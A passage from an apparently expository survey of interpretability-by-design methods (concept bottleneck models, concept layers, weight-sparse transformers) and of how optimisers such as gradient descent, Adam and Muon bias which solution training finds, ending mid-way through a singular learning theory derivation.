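A radiologist who grades arthritis from a knee x-ray looks for particular signs, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built networks that have to go through the same signs. One part of the network, g, turns the image x into a score for each of k concepts. Another part, f, computes the answer from those scores alone:

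ŷ = f(g(x))

Each training example needs a label c_j for every concept j as well as the right answer y. The developer can train both parts together by minimising this loss, summed over the examples:

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · [L₁(g₁(x), c₁) + … + L_k(g_k(x), c_k)]

L_Y penalises wrong answers, L_j penalises wrong scores for concept j, and λ sets the weight of the concept penalties. With λ = 0, the network is trained only on its behaviour.

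Suppose f computes the grade as 0.9 · narrowing + 0.5 · spurs, and g scores an x-ray at 1 for narrowing and 2 for spurs. The predicted grade is 1.9. If a radiologist sees that the spurs are an artefact of the image and sets the spur score to 0, the grade falls to 0.9. Interchange interventions usually require a search for the right activations, but here the developer already knows where each variable is.

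Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing predicted scores with the values radiologists had recorded. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The x-ray network failed this test by intervention when λ was only 0.01. Its scores drifted away from the concepts they were named after, and supplying the true values made its grades slightly worse.

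The bottleneck cost nothing in accuracy on x-rays but did on a second task, identifying 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour:

| Network | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| No concept labels | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, f and g trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, f trained on the true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |

The concepts also helped on unfamiliar inputs. Koh and colleagues trained the networks on images with each bird species pasted onto its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48.2% for the jointly trained bottleneck. Many species share each attribute, so attributes were less tied to particular backgrounds than species were.

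### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and f can use small differences in it. Suppose a network has the single concept "this is a 4" and must decide whether a handwritten digit is even. It scores sixes at 0.03 and nines, which look more like fours, at 0.08. Both scores mean "not a 4", yet f can learn to answer "even" for 0.03 and "odd" for 0.08, which researchers call leakage.

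*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the scores ĉ add about the answer y once we know the yes-or-no concepts c:

H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

H is the remaining uncertainty, in bits. If half the images are 6s and half are 9s, knowing that none is a 4 leaves one bit of uncertainty about whether a digit is even. Knowing the scores removes that uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

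Mahinpei and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, showed the effect in real networks that scored digits for "4" and "5". The scores contained much more information than the concepts themselves. Even random concepts leaked information, and adding more of them increased the leakage. A bottleneck can therefore give accurate answers through concepts unrelated to the task, and a user who reads the concepts' names would get a false explanation. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for the parts of the input behind each concept score and found that those parts did not correspond to anything meaningful.

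Mahinpei and colleagues tested three remedies: training g before f, adding unlabelled concepts to absorb the extra information, and removing correlations between concepts. None stopped leakage completely. Training g first does not fully prevent leakage because g's scores still reflect how images vary, even when g is trained without the final task.

A stricter remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. In the example, the scores for sixes and nines would both round to 0, so f could only guess. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a general trade-off, because such a bottleneck discards useful information that the chosen concepts leave out. Training f on the true concept labels also prevents it from learning to exploit the scores. This may partly explain why the bird network trained this way made more mistakes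 than the jointly trained one.

Other designs give each concept a list of numbers instead of one score. This can improve accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that it tends to increase leakage, because a list can hold more unnamed information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) keeps each concept as a yes-or-no value and models how the concepts depend on one another. When a user corrects some of them, the network resamples the others to fit both the image and the correction. It then computes the answer from these values alone.

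### Concept layers in language models

Ten concepts may be enough to describe a knee, but no short list covers everything people write about. So early work on language models kept to narrow tasks or added concepts to a model after training. *Concept Layers* (2025), for example, adds a layer that expresses a trained model's activations in terms of chosen concepts. A lender could use this layer to reduce the influence of "politics" before the model decides on a credit application.

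Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a general language model trained with a concept layer from the start. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe how Guide Labs built it. They used language models to compile a library of over 33,000 concepts, then trained an annotator to label more than a trillion tokens of text with them. The concept layer sits between the transformer and the final step that scores possible words. It splits the transformer's final activations h into three parts:

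h = k + u + r

Here k is the sum of each named concept's learned vector multiplied by that concept's score. u is the same kind of sum over about three times as many unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels, and r is the remainder. The final step is linear, so any candidate word's score splits into the same three parts. If "goal" scores 4.0, a user might find that 2.5 came from named concepts such as football, 1.2 from unnamed ones and 0.3 from the remainder.

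Madsen and colleagues define r as h − k − u, so the three parts add up to h exactly, however badly the concepts fit. This exact accounting doesn't restrict the model by itself. In the networks of Koh and colleagues, by contrast, information can reach the answer only through the concepts. Madsen and colleagues tried leaving out r, but the model lost too much ability, so they relied on training to shrink r instead, partly by randomly dropping it. After 1.35 trillion tokens of training, the concept layer accounted for 87.6% of the size of the contributions to word scores. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it doesn't show how much of the computation a person could read.

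Leakage is also still possible, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The accounting would correctly predict the effect of changing the concept's score, but its name would not fully describe what it encodes. To discourage this, they always replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels early in training, then did so less often, until the model used only its own predictions. None of their four interpretability measures tests whether a concept's score helps predict the next word beyond what its true label would.

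The evidence for the names comes mainly from reading. A language model compared each concept's name with the words that its vector promotes, and gave an average rating of 3.77 out of 5. An intervention had more mixed results. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the activations in earlier layers while the pretrained model was writing, and a language model scored the text from 0 to 2:

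| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Roughly a third of the concepts never became active, no matter how strongly the researchers intervened. They concluded that this was because the model's training had not included such interventions, so they added a later phase to train it to respond to them.

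Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Madsen and colleagues concluded from smaller models that the penalty from adding the concept layer stays fixed as models grow. However, the layer makes up about 89% of a model with 10 million parameters and only 4% of Steerling-8B. They acknowledge that this handicaps the smallest models and makes the improvement with scale look steeper than it probably is.

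### Keeping only a few connections

Concept layers require someone to choose and label the concepts. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by restricting the connections between neurons. They trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of the weights at zero. A network whose neurons each have only a few connections cannot easily spread a concept across many neurons, so the researchers expected it to represent each concept with fewer of them.

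Training starts with all the weights available. After each step of the optimiser, the computer keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. For example, keeping two of the four weights 0.9, −0.05, −0.4 and 0.02 gives 0.9, 0, −0.4 and 0. The share it keeps falls gradually, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. The zeroed weights still receive gradients, so a connection can return if a later step makes its weight large enough.

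Even a sparse model contains far more units than any one task needs. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, and pruned the model separately for each. They switched off units by fixing each one's activation at its average over the training data. They used a second round of gradient descent to search for the smallest set of units that could do the task with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right continuation.

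One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections, and works as follows on `print('hello`:

1. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At `('`, the detector is therefore positive and the other neuron negative.
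2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the detector to decide where to look. From the end of the string, it attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's value from that position. The value is negative, so the model predicts a single quotation mark.

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits by fixing everything else in the model at its average, and found that the circuits could still do their tasks. Removing the circuits from the full model severely damaged its performance. The researchers also examined three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each, and changed activations to check their descriptions of individual units.

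A circuit for nested lists passed a more demanding test by predicting mistakes that nobody had yet observed. The model must close a list with `]` or `]]`, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and another detects whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give the same average as one in five, so the circuit should treat a long nested list like a short flat one. The full model did fail on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The hand-written program for the bracket task also uses averages, but it needs only their sign, which does not depend on length.

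Across the tasks, circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. But sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. With the total size fixed, removing more weights makes circuits smaller and the model less capable. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed makes circuits smaller and the model more capable.

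Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train a leading model this way. As an alternative, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps translating between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar edit for predicting a colon had a weaker effect.

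### Whether the small circuits are real

The pruned circuit is also produced by training on outputs, so underspecification can affect it too. Drori (2026) found a clear case in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, where the task was to complete sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with a pronoun for the first person. The two people always had opposite genders in the pruning data, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's.

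The full model usually gave the right pronoun even when both people had the same gender, with an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits Drori extracted from it almost always gave the wrong pronoun. Pruning had found a rule that fitted the data but was not the one the model mainly used.

Drori also pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones. About 30 units were enough for over 95% accuracy, compared with about ten for choosing the right pronoun. In other circuits, units changed their meaning once the rest of the model was removed. Drori confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and blames the pruning rather than sparse training for these problems. Drori also set deleted units to zero, which gave smaller circuits than fixing them at their averages but may have made the circuits less faithful.

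A test that leaves the rest of the model intact avoids this problem. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They then used a language model to generate a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "near verbs of speech".

For the rule to pass on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else could undo at most 25%. The rule could also apply to no more than half of all positions, which excluded rules such as "always".

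| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence from interventions that sparse training makes weights easier to understand. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights tested still had no reliable short description.

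Limiting the number of active neurons, instead of the number of weights, can also make a network easier to understand. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer to be active at a time. Another language model described sampled neurons and used the descriptions to predict when they would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. When the researchers reversed and amplified a neuron associated with hunger, "eat" became much less likely after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to".

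Scaling remains the main obstacle for sparse weights. According to the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers still struggle to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling-8B is hundreds of times larger, but its concept layer makes only the last step readable, and an ordinary transformer still computes the scores.

### Naming variables and limiting wires

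The bracket task shows how differently the two designs constrain a network. Suppose a developer builds a bottleneck with the concepts "the counts match" and "the height never goes below zero":

| String | Counts match | Never below zero | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes | true |
| `(()` | no | yes | false |
| `()))` | no | no | false |
| `)(` | yes | no | none |

Training on the concept labels pushes the network to track the height, which training on the true-or-false labels alone does not. But f can still fit the training data by using only the matching counts, which gives Equal-Count, or by requiring both concepts, which gives Nested. With two yes-or-no concepts, f has four possible inputs, so the developer can check them all or write f by hand. The developer still has to test whether g recognises the concepts on unfamiliar strings.

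A weight-sparse transformer trained on the same strings could also learn either rule. The limit on connections might make it more likely to learn the rule that needs fewer of them, but the developer doesn't choose which rule that is. Someone would have to find the circuit after training and test it on strings like `)(`. The circuit's smaller size makes it easier to find and test, but several explanations may still fit, as Méloux and colleagues found in their small networks.

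## How the optimiser chooses among solutions

When a training task is underspecified, the solution a run reaches depends partly on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. Researchers call an optimiser's tendency to reach some solutions over other equally good ones its implicit bias, because no term in the loss expresses it.

### One equation, three answers

Take a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and train it on a single example, the input (1, 2) with the wanted output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, so the solutions form a line. Let both weights start at zero, and use half the squared error as the loss. The gradient is

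∇L(w) = (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

The first factor is a single number, so the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2). Every step of gradient descent therefore lies along (1, 2), and the weights always have the form (s, 2s). Fitting the example requires s + 4s = 5, so s = 1. Gradient descent ends at (1, 2) for any learning rate at which it converges, and the learning rate only affects how quickly it gets there.

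Other optimisers use the same gradient differently. Sign descent uses only the sign of each component and moves every weight by the same amount, so the weights stay equal and end at (5/3, 5/3) if the steps are small enough. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest gradient, which here is always w₂, so the weights end at (0, 2.5).

| Optimiser | Final weights | Sum of sizes (L1) | Length (L2) | Largest size (L∞) | Output for (1, 0) |
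|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 3 | 2.24 | 2 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | 3.33 | 2.36 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

All three solutions have zero loss, but they give different outputs for the new input (1, 0). L1, L2 and L∞ are norms, or ways of measuring the size of a list of numbers, and each optimiser has found the smallest solution by a different norm. The line of solutions is perpendicular to (1, 2), so gradient descent goes straight to the point nearest the origin. If no weight is larger than m, then w₁ + 2w₂ is at most 3m, so m must be at least 5/3, and sign descent achieves this minimum. Similarly, w₁ + 2w₂ is at most twice the sum of the weights' sizes, so that sum must be at least 2.5.

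*Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why gradient descent on any linear model ends at the solution nearest to where it started: the gradient is always a combination of the training inputs. If gradient descent starts at (3, 0) in our example, it ends at (3.4, 0.8), and the model outputs 3.4 for the new input.

The match between the other two optimisers and their norms does not always hold for squared error. All three are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length, as measured by a chosen norm. Gunasekar and colleagues tried steepest descent with another norm on a problem with two examples and three weights. The solution it reached depended on the learning rate, and even with infinitesimal steps it was not the smallest under that norm.

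With mirror descent, it is easier to predict which solution training will find. The developer chooses a convex function ψ of the weights and starts training at its minimum. If training fits the data, it ends at the solution with the smallest ψ. *A Unified Approach to Controlling Implicit Regularization via Mirror Descent* (2023) treats the choice of ψ as a way to control which solution training finds.

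### Classifiers whose weights keep growing

Developers usually train classifiers with a loss such as log(1 + e^(−u)), where u is the model's score for an example, positive if the answer is right. This loss approaches zero as u grows but never reaches it. Once a linear classifier gets every training example right, scaling up the weights always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit during training, although only their direction affects the classifier's decisions.

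Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that this direction approaches the one with the largest margin, meaning the largest gap between the decision boundary and the nearest training examples. They assume a linear model, data that some linear model can classify perfectly, a smooth loss with an exponential tail like the one above, and a small enough fixed learning rate. The starting point does not matter. After t steps the weights are

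w(t) = ŵ · log t + ρ(t),

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and ρ(t) grows much more slowly than log t.

This is because an example with score u contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−u). If two examples have scores of 1 and 2, the first counts 2.7 times as much. If the weights are ten times larger, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first counts 22,000 times as much. Eventually only the examples nearest the boundary affect the direction.

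This happens slowly. After t steps, the loss has fallen in proportion to 1/t, but the error in direction has usually fallen only in proportion to 1/log t. Halving that error therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Soudry and colleagues trained an image network for 4,000 passes through the data. After the 400th pass, its error rate on held-out images still fell slightly, from 9.1% to 8.9%, although the loss on those images rose from 0.77 to 1.18.

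Gunasekar and colleagues extended the theorem to steepest descent in any norm, using the loss e^(−u). If the steps are small enough, training converges to the classifier with the largest margin in the chosen norm from any starting point, unlike with squared error. When the only training input is (1, 2), labelled positive, the weights converge to the direction (1, 2) under gradient descent, (1, 1) under sign descent and (0, 1) under coordinate descent. The sign-descent classifier labels (3, −2) positive, and the other two label it negative.

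The results for deep networks are weaker. Soudry and colleagues could only apply their theorem exactly when a single layer is being trained and the network's ReLU units have stopped switching on and off.

### Weight decay and delayed generalisation

Weight decay makes a preference for small weights explicit. For gradient descent, it amounts to adding (δ/2) · (w₁² + w₂²) to the loss. Suppose we start the linear example at (3, 0), with a learning rate of 0.1 and δ = 0.01:

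| Steps | Output for (1, 2), trained towards 5 | Output for (1, 0), not in training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 4.99 | 3.37 |
| 700 | 4.99 | 2.19 |
| 5,000 | 4.99 | 1.01 |

The model fits its example within ten steps. Weight decay then slowly moves the weights along the line of solutions towards (1, 2), so the output for the new input keeps changing long after the training error has stopped falling. Without weight decay, the output would have stayed at 3.4.

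Something similar but more abrupt can happen in grokking, where a neural network fits its training data early, does badly on new data for a long time, and then suddenly improves. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, where 8 + 7 is 3. Power and colleagues, who described grokking in 2022, found weight decay particularly effective at improving generalisation on such tasks. One explanation is that the network first memorises the answers using large weights, and weight decay then favours a general method that needs smaller ones. This cannot be the whole explanation, because researchers have also produced grokking without weight decay.

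Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, describe grokking as a move between two basins, which are regions of weight space where the loss is close to zero. The network memorises in one basin and generalises in the other. They treat which basin is statistically preferred and when training moves between them as separate questions. Their formulas address only the first, and they studied the second by tracking small networks through training.

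### Flat minima

A minimum is flat if the loss barely rises when the weights change a little, and sharp if it rises steeply. An old hypothesis is that flat minima generalise better, and that the noise from training on small random batches keeps a network out of sharp ones.

However, two settings of the weights can compute the same function and differ greatly in flatness. For the earlier network f(x) = b · a · x, trained to output 1 for the input 1 with half the squared error as the loss, the steepest curvature at any solution is a² + b². This is 2 at a = 1, b = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1, although the two networks generalise equally well. Dinh and colleagues made this objection in 2017. Cullen and colleagues write that attempts to repair curvature measures tend to work only for limited kinds of rescaling. They instead use the local learning coefficient, a measure of volume that does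 not depend on how the developer writes down the weights.

Flatness in the original weights can still affect where training ends. Near a minimum, gradient descent is unstable if the curvature exceeds 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.05 the limit is 40, so the tiny network can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1), where each step would overshoot and make the error about four times larger. A larger learning rate therefore rules out sharper solutions, but here that changes only the weights, not the function they compute.

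### Designing optimisers for their solutions

Developers mostly judge optimisers by speed. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers should also design optimisers to produce particular kinds of solution. Such an optimiser would place a soft constraint on what the network learns.

Many optimisers multiply the gradient by a matrix P, called a preconditioner:

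w ← w − η · P · ∇L(w)

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from random batches, has no preconditioner. Adam, the usual default, has a diagonal one, which scales each weight's step separately according to the size of its recent gradients. AdamW is Adam with a modified form of weight decay. Shampoo's preconditioner also has entries off the diagonal, so it can account for how changing one weight affects another's gradient.

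Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three tasks in sequence. Each task used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled differently. They tuned each of the three optimisers separately and started them from the same initial weights in each of ten trials. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average accuracy over all three tasks. Because training on each task stopped when test performance was best, they attribute the advantage to less forgetting.

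The Shampoo network's activations also had a lower effective rank than those of the SGD and AdamW networks, meaning, roughly, that they varied in fewer independent directions. Pascanu and colleagues suggest that SGD overshoots and corrects itself, and that this wasted movement spreads information over more directions than necessary. A more compact representation would then leave more room for the next task. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out explanations based on other differences between the optimisers.

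A further test compared only Adam and Shampoo. Networks learned to recognise 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, without seeing earlier digits again. The Adam network was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering its learning rate did not help. The Shampoo network also forgot, but it kept some ability on earlier pairs. Its activations for different digits overlapped less than the Adam network's, as measured by cosine similarity, which is how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction.

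The other main example is an optimiser that favours sparsity, adapted from an earlier method, Power-propagation. It multiplies each component of the gradient by |w|^β, where w is the corresponding weight and β is a positive number. Small weights barely move unless the network cannot lower the loss in any other way, so many stay near zero and the developer can delete them afterwards.

In the linear example, suppose both weights start at 0.01, β = 1 and the steps are very small. Each weight now grows in proportion to its size, and w₂ grows at twice the percentage rate of w₁. When w₁ has grown 15.6-fold, w₂ has grown 15.6² ≈ 242-fold, and the weights (0.16, 2.42) fit the example. This is close to the sparse solution (0, 2.5) that coordinate descent found. However, training is slower and needs careful tuning.

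Pascanu and colleagues accept that a developer could get the same result by rewriting the model's weights in another form, as Power-propagation originally did, but they argue that some biases may be easier to express in the optimiser. A developer fine-tuning a large pretrained model also can't easily change its architecture, but can still choose how to train it. They also consider the objection that people shouldn't build in biases by hand at all, and reply that every training method already has some, so it is better to understand and use them.

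### Muon and Adam

Muon, introduced in 2024, has become a popular alternative to Adam because it trains language models quickly. It treats each layer's gradient as a matrix, which is a sum of independent patterns of change, each with a strength called its singular value. Muon keeps the patterns but makes their strengths roughly equal. If the gradient is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1, gradient descent moves four times as far in the first direction as in the second, whereas idealised Muon moves equally far in both.

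*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the margin results to these optimisers. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Suppose the learning rate shrinks suitably and the direction of the weights converges, with every training example classified correctly. Then Adam, like sign descent, approaches a direction that satisfies the usual conditions for maximising the margin in the L∞ norm, though another direction may have a larger margin. The same holds for Muon, except that the norm is the most that any layer's weight matrix can stretch a vector.

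In another experiment, two-layer networks learned to tell even digits from odd ones. Muon gave the largest margin in its own norm, while Adam and a version of sign descent with momentum gave the largest margins in L∞.

These theorems leave out details of the software. To avoid dividing by zero, Muon adds a small constant, by default 10⁻⁷, to the size of the gradient. Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026), in *From Spectral to Frobenius*, proved that in linear classification this constant, together with Muon's approximate method of equalising strengths, changes the final answer. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, Muon's step is almost proportional to the gradient, so it ends up with the same maximum-margin direction as gradient descent. Gronich and Vardi left out the equivalent constant in Adam because it is usually negligible during real training. Both results assume that training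 continues forever, so neither shows what a network looks like when a developer stops training it.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, looked at the order in which networks learn. In a two-layer linear network, suppose θ is the strength of a feature so far and λ is its target strength. Under standard simplifying assumptions, and ignoring constant factors, θ grows at these rates:

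- Gradient descent: θ · (λ − θ)
- Idealised Muon: √θ, until θ reaches λ

If two features with targets of 4 and 1 both start at 0.001, gradient descent brings the stronger one halfway to its target before the weaker one reaches 1% of its own. With Muon, both grow at the same rate, so the weaker one reaches its target first. Unlike Muon, gradient descent therefore passes through simpler solutions on the way to complicated ones.

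The choice of optimiser affected generalisation in a task with seven input sources and seven output channels, where every source encoded the same four numbers differently. The network saw only 14 of the 49 pairings during training. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted these perfectly, but only the SGD network was right on the other pairings. In a second task, small transformers learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The transformer trained with SGD handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as the step of 2, but the one trained with full Muon did badly on −2.

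Learning simple things first is not always an advantage. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that gradient descent found a straight decision boundary on synthetic data where Adam found a more accurate curved one. Adam also did better on datasets with misleading correlations. Dragutinović and colleagues tested such a correlation by adding a pixel to each image of a digit, placed so that its position revealed the label. When the pixel was faint, the network trained with SGD relied more on the digit itself and did better than the one trained with Muon once the pixel was removed. Muon did better when the pixel was bright. Which optimiser is better therefore depends on whether the feature the developer wants the network to use is the stronger one in the data.

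Batch size also matters, because noise from small batches can restore the one-by-one order in Muon, as Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential*. Suppose the true gradient for a feature is 0.1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The noisy gradient is positive only slightly more often than negative, so its sign averages 0.08. For a true gradient of 0.2, the sign averages 0.16. The average step is again roughly proportional to the gradient, so stronger features grow faster. In a simple linear network, sign descent on the full dataset fitted the training data with a dense and wrong solution, while sign descent with small batches recovered the sparse target.

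In a 162-million-parameter language model, however, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank by only 0.6%.

An optimiser's effect on rank can also differ between tasks. Without its memory of past gradients, Shampoo takes the same step as idealised Muon. Yet Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo gave a lower effective rank than SGD, while simplified Muon gave a higher one in the task with seven sources. Shampoo's memory, the task or the batch size could explain the difference, but nobody has tested them together. A developer who wants low-rank solutions therefore can't choose an optimiser by its name alone.

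### The path or the volume

These studies attribute a network's preferences to the path the optimiser takes. Another explanation is that simple functions occupy more of weight space, so almost any search that fits the data tends to find one. For example, a single unit that outputs max(0, a·x + b), with a and b drawn evenly between −1 and 1, outputs zero for every x between 0 and 1 in 37.5% of cases. Most other functions it can compute come from only one setting of a and b.

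In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard and colleagues (2021) estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give each possible function. The estimates correlated strongly with how often SGD found those functions, so they concluded that SGD favours some functions mainly because those functions occupy more of weight space. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained networks without gradients. One of their methods draws random weights until a network fits the data. On small problems, the resulting networks generalised about as well as those trained with SGD.

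The limitation to small problems is hard to avoid. If random networks labelled each example by coin flip, finding one that fits 30 examples would require sampling about a billion networks.

The two explanations often make the same prediction. In the linear example, suppose we draw both weights from the same bell curve centred on zero and keep only the pairs with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. Their average is (1, 2), which is where gradient descent ends. But sign descent ends at (5/3, 5/3), and volume cannot explain the difference, because the solutions and their volumes are the same for both optimisers. Nor can volume explain why the networks generalised with SGD but not with simplified Muon. Volume may explain why fitting the data so often gives a sensible function, and the optimiser's path can still determine which of the remaining functions a particular run finds.

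### Asking for a particular algorithm

A developer can use the optimiser to favour small, sparse or low-rank weights, but Soudry and colleagues note that it is generally unclear what a preference about weights implies about the function. In the bracket task, weight decay influenced whether networks learned Equal-Count or Nested, but Li and colleagues discovered this by training hundreds of networks. To use weight decay to favour Nested, a developer would need to know beforehand that Nested needs smaller weights than Equal-Count in that architecture. Even then, the developer would not have specified whether the network should compute Nested by keeping a running height or by deleting adjacent pairs.

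None of the researchers whose experiments are described here specified an algorithm in advance and chose an optimiser to produce it. Pascanu and colleagues would like networks to discover the general procedure for adding two numbers, but they present this as an aim. Grokking comes closest, since networks trained on modular addition do arrive at a definite general method. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that one such transformer used sines and cosines, but they learned this only by examining its internal workings after training.

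## Choosing training data to select an algorithm

A developer can choose between the bracket rules more directly through the training data than through the optimiser, because a few strings like `)(`, marked as false, rule out Equal-Count. Wang and Murfet asked whether a developer could also steer a network towards one rule by changing the mix of ordinary training strings, on which both rules give the right answer.

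In a method called patterning, the developer chooses a change to make inside the network, such as strengthening a circuit, and then computes how much more or less each training example should count to produce that change. The calculation comes from singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights compute the same function.

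### Which solution the posterior favours

Instead of following an optimiser step by step, singular learning theory describes learning with a posterior, which gives every setting of the weights a probability in light of the data. If L(w) is the average loss on n examples, then

p(w) ∝ prior(w) · e^(−n·L(w)).

A solution such as Nested occupies a region of weight space. Its total probability depends on how low the loss is there and on how large a volume of we ​ight settings around the lowest point has almost the same loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. A lower λ therefore means a larger volume.

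For a single weight w with loss w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so λ = 1/2. A loss of w⁴ is flatter near zero and gives λ = 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to λ. The earlier network f(x) = b · a · x, trained to output 1 for the input 1, has two weights, but moving along the curve ab = 1 doesn't change the loss, so λ is 1/2 rather than 1.

For two solutions A and B, and leaving out smaller terms,

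log(odds of A over B) ≈ n · (L_B − L_A) + (λ_B − λ_A) · log n.

With enough data, the posterior favours the solution with the lower loss, because n grows faster than log n. If the losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the posterior favours the solution with the lower coefficient. With a million examples, a difference of 0.5 between the coefficients gives odds of a thousand to one in that solution's favour. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for changes to the bracket data that would raise one rule's coefficient relative to the other's.

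Nobody can compute these volumes for a real network, so researchers estimate λ by sampling. They start at the trained weights and run gradient descent with added noise and a pull back towards the start. They then multiply the average rise in loss by nβ, where β sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. Unlike λ itself, the estimate depends on how steep the loss is. If moving the weights a distance u in some direction raises the loss by ½μu², and the pull has strength γ, that direction adds

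½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

to the estimate. Wang and Murfet used nβ = 100 and γ = 500 for the bracket task, so a direction with μ = 5 adds 0.25 and one with μ = 10 adds 0.33. In the exact theory, both add 1/2. A new mix of data can therefore change the estimate just by making the loss steeper around a solution.

### Measuring the response to a small change

An observable, φ(w), is any number that depends on the weights. One example is how much the loss rises when a single attention head's weights vary and all other weights stay fixed. ⟨φ⟩ is the observable's average over the posterior. The susceptibility of φ to a training example x is 1/(nβ) times the rate at which ⟨φ⟩ changes as x's share of the dataset increases slightly.

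Measuring this directly would mean changing the data and sampling again for every example. A standard result from physics avoids that. Suppose the developer shifts a fraction h of the weight onto x. The loss changes from L to L + h·Δ, where Δ(w) is the loss on x minus the average loss. Each setting's probability is then multiplied by

e^(−nβh·Δ(w)) ≈ 1 − nβh·Δ(w)

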